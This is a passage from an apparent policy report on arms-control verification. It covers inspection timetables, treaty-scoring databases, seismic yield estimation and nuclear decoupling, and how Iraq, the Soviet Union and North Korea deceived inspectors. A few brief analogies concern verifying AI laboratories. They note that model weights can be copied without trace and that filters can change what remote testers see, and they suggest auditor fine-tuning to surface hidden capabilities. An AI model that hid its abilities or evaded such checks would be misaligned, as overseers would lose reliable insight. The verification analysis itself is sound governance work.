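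After inspectors missed much of Iraq's weapons programme, the IAEA approved a Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in 1997. States that accept it declare all their nuclear fuel-cycle activities, including work that involves no nuclear material. The agency also gains "complementary access" to check that a site has no undeclared material or activities, or to resolve a question about the state's declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting any location it specifies beyond the declared ones. Certain visits at declared nuclear facilities require only two hours' notice.

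The host can use managed access to protect commercial or other secrets. If it says it cannot admit inspectors to a location, it must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the agency in another way. But the protocol sets no deadline for settling a dispute, so 24 hours' notice does not guarantee access 24 hours later.

National law can add conditions on access. A US statute reproduced by CounselStack allows complementary access only after the government has given written notice to the site's owner, operator or occupant. Any treaty that covered privately owned AI laboratories would need similar national laws to apply a government's commitments to company sites.

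### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows challenge inspections, which go further than any of these visits. The inspected state cannot refuse one, but the convention's Executive Council can stop it by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of the request. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the procedure for inspections that go ahead.

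Suppose that state A suspects state B of making nerve agent at a pesticide plant that B has never declared. One building there legally makes secret guidance parts for B's air force. The deadlines and rights in this hypothetical case come from the annex.

1. **The request.** A tells the organisation that runs the convention what it suspects and why, and names an observer to go with the team. The inspectors cannot be nationals of A or B. B learns the location at least 12 hours before they land.
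2. **Hour 0, arrival.** B objects to the boundary that A has drawn around the site. By hour 24 it must propose another, which has to include everything inside A's. By hour 12 it must also start recording the vehicles that leave.
3. **Hour 36, the fence.** Even without agreement on the boundary, B must have brought the team to the one it proposed. The inspectors now watch the exits themselves. They can check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. They can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip 50 metres wide outside the boundary.
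4. **Hour 108, the latest time for entry.** The two sides can argue about the boundary for up to 72 hours after the team reaches it, and then B's version becomes final. B must give some access inside the area that A named by hour 108.
5. **The briefing.** B provides a map and points out which areas it considers sensitive. The inspectors write a plan that lists where they want to go, and negotiate it with B.
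6. **The guidance building.** B removes papers, logs off its computers and puts covers over the guidance parts. When the inspectors ask about one large covered object, B lifts part of the cover to show that it is not a chemical reactor.
7. **The storerooms.** B has 20 storerooms and offers to let the inspectors choose any eight. For the other 12, it lets them look in from the doorway.
8. **The samples.** B limits the analysis to whether chemicals on the convention's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. The inspectors can find traces of nerve agent without learning the pesticide recipe.
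9. **The report.** The team must finish within 84 hours unless B agrees to more. B can mark confidential material in the draft report, but the organisation's secretariat decides what to remove. The report must also say how much access B gave, and whether it was enough for the inspectors to do their job.

If one of the 20 storerooms held forbidden equipment, inspectors choosing at random would have only a 40% chance of picking it, so B must also make every reasonable effort to show that the rooms and objects it protected are not being used for anything forbidden. B can usually choose how to do this. If its efforts fall short, the inspectors cannot force their way in, but they can report that they were unable to settle the question.

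The timetable favours the host more than "short notice" suggests. B may have five days between learning the location and letting anyone in, and for roughly the first day it does not have to record what leaves the site. It could remove documents or small equipment, but removing every chemical trace from the soil and drains would be harder. Model weights can fit on a portable drive, and copying them need not leave any trace at the site, so the same timetable would be a much weaker safeguard at an AI laboratory.

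No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against a determined cheat.

### Twenty-four days in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six world powers and the European Union kept the Additional Protocol's right of access and added a deadline. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* describes the opening stages of the process. If the IAEA suspected undeclared activity, it would first explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the IAEA, the agency could request access in writing, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree on an inspection or an alternative.

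If they failed, the dispute went to a Joint Commission of the parties. The European External Action Service's *Joint Commission* says this body had to meet within three days of a request. The commission had seven days in total to decide, and five of its eight members could settle the matter over Iran's objection. Iran then had three days to comply. The NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, points out that no other international instrument gave the IAEA such a way to force access to a suspicious site. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts the procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that an earlier outline of the deal seemed to promise.

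Both descriptions are fair. Twenty-four days is long compared with the five in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the count began only when the IAEA formally requested access, after it had asked Iran to explain. But the Additional Protocol by itself had no deadline. The INSS, an Israeli research institute, notes that only the IAEA could start the process under the deal, so a government with its own suspicions had to persuade the agency first.

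Other parts of the deal gave inspectors closer access. Under the annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, Iran had to let the IAEA count and number the rotor tubes of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and continuously monitor the equipment used to make the tubes. The same annex banned Iran from designing or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, but the paragraph containing that ban does not describe any way to check it. This contrast is relevant to AI because most of what a verifier would want to check is software.

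### Counting the provisions

Researchers have looked for patterns across these texts using a database of 99 verification mechanisms in agreements made between 1959 and 2015, kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the parties' own inspectors, who handle nearly all verification in bilateral treaties, carried out only 53% of the mechanisms in multilateral ones. Bodies created by the treaty carried out 26%, and existing outside bodies carried out 21%.

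Institutions are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge inspection provisions in the database, but for only 21% of all mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspectorate's findings as political. This is plausible, but 13 provisions are too few to distinguish it from other explanations. For example, a treaty with many members may need a permanent inspectorate whether or not it allows challenge inspections.

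Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments. US-Soviet arms control offers limited support for this, because American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites on equal terms, while a laboratory has no right to inspect the government in return.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report that all ten clauses protecting national technical means from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, appear in bilateral treaties. They conclude that such protection would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. However, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 nuclear test ban are both multilateral and forbid such interference, so the pattern may come from what the database covers or how its compilers classified the clauses.

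*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) used the database to give each agreement a verification score from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, how automatically inspections start, provisions for national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.7 |
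| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions that Wan and colleagues attribute to politics. Most of the highest-scoring treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons to demand rigorous checks and similar power to insist on them.

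The scores depend on weights chosen by Wan and colleagues, who gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. Their online tool lets users change these weights. Counting mechanisms raises the scores of long, detailed treaties. Two types of inspection under New START provided nearly the same information as nine under START, so a simpler design could lower a treaty's score with little loss of information to inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty gives observers complete freedom of access to every part of Antarctica at any time, yet it scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

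All three analyses came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and they differ on how many treaties the database covers. Chennery and colleagues give 31, as do Wan and colleagues, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33. The difference hardly affects the broad contrast between bilateral and multilateral treaties, but it is a reason not to rely on small gaps between scores.

The database also records what treaties allow, which can differ greatly from what inspectors do. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, an official tally, shows that by October of the treaty's second year the United States had made 14 of its 18 permitted visits and Russia had made 12. A count of written provisions treats the right to these visits the same as the right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no state has used.

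## What remote monitoring caught and missed

Satellites and seismometers work every day, not only when a visit is scheduled, so they have a much longer operating record than inspectors. Their record is good for large weapons in fixed places, but poorer for facilities whose purpose is disputed and for very small nuclear explosions.

### Counting from orbit

In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellites had photographed enough of the country that US intelligence cut its estimate of launchers in service to between 10 and 25.

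The Interim Agreement of 1972 depended on the same kind of count, because its freeze on land-based launchers did not include a number. The Americans counted 1,618 Soviet launchers, including some still under construction, against 1,054 of their own.

Silos suited satellite monitoring because they took a long time to build and could not move. Missile submarines came from a handful of shipyards, and analysts could count the launch tubes in satellite images while workers fitted the boats out. Heavy bombers needed long runways and usually stood in the open. When the United States scrapped B-52 bombers under START, it cut them up in the Arizona desert and left the pieces outside for Russian satellites to photograph.

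Small mobile missiles were much harder to find. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, which the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union had supplied them before it signed the treaty, and the US government had not known about them.

Baker reviewed the record and found no known major failure of the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty. For missiles, that system combined satellites with inspections, so its success can't be attributed to satellites alone. The record would also omit any violation that nobody discovered.

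### A radar in the wrong place

In mid-1983 an American satellite photographed a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the border, facing outward, because one deep inside the country could also help direct a nationwide missile defence. No one disputed that this radar stood about 800 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across several thousand kilometres of Soviet territory.

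The two governments disagreed about the radar's purpose. The treaty exempted radars that tracked objects in space, and the Soviet government said this was one. American officials answered that it looked almost the same as known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed in a poor direction for tracking satellites. It would also close a gap in Soviet warning of missiles fired from submarines in the North Pacific. Some officials suspected the more ambitious purpose of directing missile defences during a battle. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and dropped the qualification a year later.

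In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress and a few advisers visit the radar site. In about four hours they found an unfinished building with no working electronics and without the protection against attack that a battle-management radar would need. This weakened the most alarming theory, that the radar was meant for battle management, but the visitors could not tell from an empty building whether the finished radar would track satellites or warn of missiles. They concluded that the site did not yet violate the treaty because it was not yet a radar, while the administration maintained that building it was already a violation.

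Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze ended the argument in October 1989, when he told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. His government had agreed the month before to dismantle it. Soviet planners had chosen the site largely because building there was easier and cheaper than in the far north, where the treaty would have allowed an early-warning radar.

If the rule had depended only on location and direction, the case would have been settled in 1983. But it exempted space tracking, so compliance depended on purpose, which neither the photographs nor the visit could establish. An agreement that limited large AI data centres but exempted those used for medical research would have the same weakness.

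### One reading, two yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Both countries said they would respect the limit from 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. The United States had to estimate the yield of Soviet tests using seismometers thousands of kilometres away.

Seismologists start with P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The body-wave magnitude, m_b, is a logarithmic measure of their size, corrected for distance, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. To convert a magnitude into a yield, Y, seismologists fit a line to explosions whose yields they already know:

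m_b = a + b log Y

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the values that other researchers had found for the main American and Soviet test sites, with Y in kilotons:

- Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test registers magnitude 6.1. With the Nevada formula, log Y is (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.69, so the yield is about 490 kilotons and the test is a flagrant violation. With the Semipalatinsk formula, log Y is (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.20, so the yield is about 160 kilotons.

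The mistake could also make a compliant country appear to have broken the limit. A legal test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk would register a magnitude of about 6.08, and an analyst who applied the Nevada formula would report about 470 kilotons.

The formulas differ mainly because the upper mantle under Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the P waves' energy than the mantle under the old, stable crust of Kazakhstan. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that failing to allow for such differences had led to overestimates of Soviet yields and false claims of cheating. Surface waves, which travel through the Earth's outer layers, provided a separate way to estimate yields. Those estimates put the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 at nearly the same yield, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet government was testing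 right up to the limit.

Yield estimates were uncertain even with the right site's formula. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude could move the 160-kiloton estimate as low as about 115 or as high as about 215. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives another pair of formulas, which convert a magnitude of 6.1 into about 390 kilotons for Nevada and 140 for Semipalatinsk. The two formulas for the Soviet site therefore put the same test on opposite sides of the 150-kiloton limit. With this much uncertainty, an estimate slightly above the limit was poor evidence of a violation.

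### Two explosions to calibrate the instruments

Better seismometers could not fix this, because the missing information was the true yield of some explosions at the Soviet site. The Soviet Union could have supplied it, but the United States had little reason to trust its figures. In 1960, Soviet negotiators reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion produced as strong a signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American who had co-written the original paper on muffling nuclear tests, rejected the claim because the Russians had "not given any confirmatory details".

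The Soviet figure was probably about right. Khalturin and colleagues later derived a formula for the strongest signal a given charge can produce in hard rock. It gives a magnitude of about 4.5 for 660 tons, which corresponds to an explosion of roughly 5 kilotons in Nevada.

According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the 1974 treaty was still stalled in the Senate by the late 1980s because of arguments over Soviet cheating. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at each country's main test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September.

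The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom upwards, and electrical pulses sent along it measured how quickly it shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the same rock, so the speed gave the yield without any information about the mantle. Distant seismometers recorded the same explosions. The two sides also exchanged data on five earlier tests at each site.

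One explosion of known yield makes every other reading from that site more useful. If it had yield Y₀ and magnitude m₀, then another explosion there with magnitude m has a yield of:

Y = Y₀ × 10^((m − m₀)/b)

The troublesome constant a cancels out. Suppose inspectors measured one explosion at 110 kilotons and another registered a magnitude 0.1 higher. If b is 0.75, the second explosion yielded about 150 kilotons. The correction works only where the geology is similar. Even within the Semipalatinsk site, explosions of the same yield in two different areas differed by about 0.07 in magnitude, enough to change an estimated yield by roughly a quarter.

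The experiment did not persuade Washington to rely on seismology alone. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to take measurements on site when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons, and the treaty finally took effect that December. But a few days of on-site access had helped analysts read years of earlier records from distant seismic stations more accurately.

An AI company could offer a similar calibration by letting an auditor fine-tune one model to bring out its hidden abilities and measure how much its test scores rise. The auditor could then use the difference to interpret black-box scores from closely related models. This correction would probably go out of date sooner, because rock changes very little between tests, while a company may release a new model every few months.

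### The worldwide network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until nine more of the 44 states it names ratify it, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring network. According to a statement from the CTBTO (2026), 307 of a planned 337 facilities are certified. They detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material.

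Daley points out that an international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and testing concepts for this system before governments agreed to the treaty. One task was to tell explosions from earthquakes, which seismologists could not always do when the Soviet and American governments argued over inspection quotas in 1963. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and makes strong P waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, usually makes relatively stronger shear waves. Many earthquakes can also be identified by their depth, because they start far deeper than anyone can drill.

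Some stations combine many seismometers into an array. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that an array's sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 instruments can in theory detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest signal a single instrument can detect.

The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton and registered about magnitude 4.1. A station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon from it about two weeks later. After the second test, in 2009, the network found no radioactive trace, and analysts had to rely on the seismic record. The largest, in 2017, registered about magnitude 6.1, as in the example above. North Korea had allowed no calibration, and estimates of the yield ranged from roughly 100 to more than 250 kilotons.

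In October 2025 the head of the CTBTO said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere", citing North Korea's six tests as evidence (Floyd, 2025, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). But North Korea announced all six. They show that the network can detect tests of that size at that site, but they are weak evidence of how well it would detect a smaller test that a state was trying to hide.

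The CTBTO itself makes the more modest claim that its network can now detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, or about magnitude 4.2 by the Semipalatinsk formula. Kitov estimates that the network's catalogue for part of north-western China and its surroundings is complete only above magnitude 4.0, so it misses many smaller events.

False alarms were less of a problem than experts had feared. Mines and builders worldwide used about five million tons of explosives a year in the 1990s, and the usual formula implied that seismometers would detect several of their blasts every hour. Khalturin and colleagues found that the real number was about a hundred times lower. Mining companies usually fire many small charges in sequence, which makes a much weaker signal than one large charge.

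### Muffling an explosion

A state can also weaken the seismic signal on purpose by detonating the bomb in a large underground cavity, as opponents of a test ban had warned. Seismologists call this decoupling. A bomb buried tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a cavity, the gas pressure falls before it reaches the walls, so they flex and spring back, and the waves are weaker.

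The United States tried muffling a nuclear explosion in a cavity in 1966, when it set off a 380-ton blast in a Mississippi salt dome, in the hole left by an earlier test. The largest reduction on record, in salt, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 National Academy of Sciences report that expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in harder rock. Kitov gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, based on chemical explosions.

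Decoupling by a factor of 20 could in theory make a 10-kiloton test look like a 500-tonne one, but the cavity would be difficult to dig. Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, or some 33,000 cubic metres. The volume must grow in proportion to the yield, so ten kilotons would need a radius of about 43 metres. Satellites might spot the excavated rock, and radioactive gas could leak through cracks. Decoupling is therefore much better for hiding small tests than large ones.

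### The alleged test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno (2026), the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He also said China had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 GMT and its seismic magnitude as about 2.75.

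The CTBTO (2026) responded to the first allegation the same day. It said that its network had detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the day of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. China's ambassador in Vienna cited that statement on 11 February to reject the accusation, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026). A ministry spokesman in Beijing called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

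On 17 February, the CTBTO added that its network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, near the alleged time. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the CTBTO could not confidently determine their cause from this data alone. The two statements are compatible, but the second is much less helpful to China.

The seismic formulas give a rough estimate of the explosive yield that could produce a magnitude of 2.75. *Geology of the Chinese nuclear test site near Lop Nor* (1994) suggests that the site resembles Semipalatinsk more than Nevada, and the Semipalatinsk formula converts 2.75 to about 5 tonnes for an explosion without a cavity. Multiplying that yield by the published decoupling factors gives the size of larger tests in a cavity that might produce the same magnitude.

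| Setting | Decoupling factor | Yield that would register 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 1 | About 5 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | About 27 to 54 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | About 110 to 220 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | 70 | About 380 tonnes |

These figures are rough because the formula comes mostly from much larger explosions. The Nevada formula would make them all nearly seven times higher. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the area suitable for decoupling because of its salt lake. But Liang notes that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock, which makes the factor of 70 less likely.

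The table also assumes that there was an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that P waves were strong relative to shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The 12-second gap is equally ambiguous. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, which reprints part of a report from the journal *Science*, explains that a second jolt could come from either a cavity collapsing after an explosion or a second earthquake.

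The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, but the locations of such weak events are too uncertain for that distance to rule out an explosion and a collapse in the same cavity.

Satellite images also left it unclear whether a test had taken place. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They could not rule out a test elsewhere on the large site, or one that left nothing visible on the surface.

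Kitov reanalysed the network's data for 21 to 23 June, looking for signals like those of 76 known events. This technique can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. The search found 30 events in the region. The official catalogue had listed only one of them, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Most of the 30 happened during the day, which suggests mining and other industry, but the search did not establish what caused them. Kitov did not identify any as a nuclear explosion.

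An inspection might have helped if it had happened soon afterwards, because the most useful radioactive gases decay within weeks or months. The treaty lets inspectors search for these gases and drill for debris, but only once it is in force. It also limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across, so one inspection could not cover both of the CTBTO's estimated locations. American intelligence may have other evidence, but the published data do not establish that China tested a weapon.

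How much this uncertainty matters depends on what size of test governments want to rule out. Liang reports the 2012 panel's view that tests below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and some simple designs, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced ones. An explosion that registers magnitude 2.75 could fall in either range, depending on the cavity.

The United States is trying to narrow that uncertainty. In September 2026, it set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026). The data should improve the models, but they come from Nevada rock. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's test sites, which could provide some of the missing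 local knowledge.

### When distance was enough

Remote monitoring worked when a violation had to leave a large physical sign that the violator could not easily hide, such as a field of new silos or an explosion well above 150 kilotons. Governments also had to accept that they might miss small violations. A ban on every nuclear explosion, however small, is harder to verify from a distance than a limit of 150 kilotons.

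Rules were easiest to check when they covered something sensors could measure, such as the number of silos. Judgements about hidden activity or purpose were much less reliable, as the United States found in Iraq in 2003. When a measurement needed interpretation, a little local knowledge made a large difference, and the monitored country usually had to provide it.

Large AI data centres meet the first condition, but a model's answers to a remote tester do not. A company can change those answers overnight by adding a filter, whereas a state that wants to muffle a one-kiloton explosion has to dig out about 33,000 cubic metres of rock.

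## Deception under inspection: Iraq, the Soviet Union, North Korea and Iran

Inspectors can reach the wrong conclusion even after gaining access to a site. Iraq, the Soviet Union, North Korea and Iran all hid weapons-related work from inspectors, in one case a short walk from the buildings under inspection. But in 2002 and 2003, when foreign intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, inspectors there found none.

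### Iraq's secret enrichment programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors made twice-yearly visits to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that Iraqi officials escorted inspectors to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to protect against air attack, hid the rest.

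Iraq was working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb while inspectors checked the material it had declared, as their agreement required. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that the secret programme went undetected for a decade. The IAEA had other such failures. Baker finds that its older system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

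Governments knew some things that the IAEA did not. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the IAEA's team in Iraq, gives the example of a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that secretly produced uranium concentrate. The United States knew about it and bombed it on the third night of the air campaign.

After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq and question anyone. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found that Iraq had stripped the bombed buildings and scattered debris to hide evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply, but Perricos says they came back thinking it was a chemical plant with no nuclear purpose. A veteran of the American wartime bomb project then looked at their photographs and recognised the layout of a plant for calutrons,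 machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes.

Reconnaissance photographs then showed that, just after the first team left, Iraq had dug up some large discs near Tuwaitha and taken them away. Inspectors followed them to a military camp, but guards kept the team out for three days, and by then the discs had gone. The inspectors tried again at another camp, this time without saying where they were going. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying calutron parts.

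On 7 July, eight weeks after the first team arrived, Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors acted on another intelligence tip and raided two office buildings in Baghdad. They found a progress report on the bomb's design. When they refused to give the documents back, Iraqi officials held them in a car park for four days.

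Iraq still hid the main design centre for its centrifuges, at Rashdiyah, by claiming that the work had been done at Tuwaitha. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. He then told inspectors that the false location was meant "to divert attention", according to UNSCOM's record of the interview, *Note for the File*.

### Iraq's biological weapons

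Iraq kept up a much bigger lie about its biological programme for four years, telling inspectors in the country that ten people had done a little defensive research. UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes, made its first biological inspection in August 1991. By 1995 it was monitoring 79 biological sites, including breweries and dairies, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

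One of the 79 was Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal feed plant. UNSCOM inspected it more than 20 times between April and October 1995 and had cameras there. Iraq had built it to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin, but the same fermenters could serve a civilian factory, so watching them in 1995 could not establish what they had made in 1990.

UNSCOM made more progress by tracing growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes before 1991 and that monitors found 22 tonnes unused. That left about 20 tonnes to explain, far more than Iraqi hospitals needed to diagnose infections. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM tried to match all the imported media and equipment to known uses. According to FAS, this work strengthened suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant.

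On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but it denied putting any into weapons. It was under pressure over the missing growth media, and it also hoped that an admission would help to end the UN's oil embargo. Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August Iraqi officials directed the inspectors to a farm that they said belonged to Kamel. A locked chicken house there contained more than half a million pages of documents.

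The documents also showed that UNSCOM had come close to a false negative on chemical weapons. In June its chairman had reported that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was complete. Iraq's declaration at the time described a brief, failed laboratory project to make the nerve agent VX. The new evidence showed that the project had run from 1985 to 1990 and had reached industrial scale.

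### The Soviet Union's civilian laboratories

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then expanded its programme. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories which it presented as purely civilian. National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* explains that the programme was more secret than the nuclear one because the treaty made it illegal.

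The West had one strong clue, a 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no outsiders could take samples at the laboratory to check.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet documents to trace what happened next. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Soviet officials had drafted this answer for him, and some of them were also misleading President Mikhail Gorbachev.

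After long negotiations, British and American experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Their hosts had had more than a year to prepare since Pasechnik's defection, and told them that the work was for vaccines and other civilian uses. But the visitors knew from Pasechnik what to ask about. At a virus institute in Siberia, an employee told the British scientist David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox. The institute's managers quickly denied this, because international rules allowed live smallpox virus at only two places and the institute was not one of them.

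The visitors left more suspicious than before, but without proof. The Guardian (2001) reports that Western officials at first treated Pasechnik's account with caution, and that a second defector, Biopreparat's chief scientist Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed it in 1992. Alibekov, writing as Ken Alibek, says in *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, also in 1992. It had taken about fifteen years for the first insider to expose Biopreparat, and about three more for the government to admit to it.

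A guided visit can also fail to reassure people about an honest host. The United States had ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation some of its former weapons laboratories, which it was converting to cancer research. The delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial, and the Soviet security service kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. The service may well have known this was false, but seeing one group of empty laboratories could not have ruled out secret work elsewhere.

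### North Korea's plutonium

In North Korea, inspectors themselves found the first firm evidence of deception, at a declared site. In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the Yongbyon laboratory where North Korea had done this and had the dust analysed.

Separated plutonium contains its own clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, then the number of years since separation, t, is approximately:

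t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R)

Plutonium separated one year before the measurement would have an R of about 0.05, rising to 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If it had separated all its plutonium in one operation, they should have given one date.

The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. Inspectors could have estimated the amount from the waste, and American satellite photographs showed two sites near the laboratory where North Korea seemed to have stored waste. In September 1992 inspectors visited a building at one of the sites and saw only one storey. Photographs taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which workers had since buried.

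In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. Kelley notes that the agency has rarely used its right to demand such inspections. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sampling had exposed the lie within a year of the declaration, but inspectors were never able to measure the waste, and the missing quantity remained in dispute.

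### Iran's undeclared sites

Outsiders exposed Iran's two main enrichment plants. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited it the following February. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because its agreement with the IAEA at the time required it to do so only six months before nuclear material arrived.

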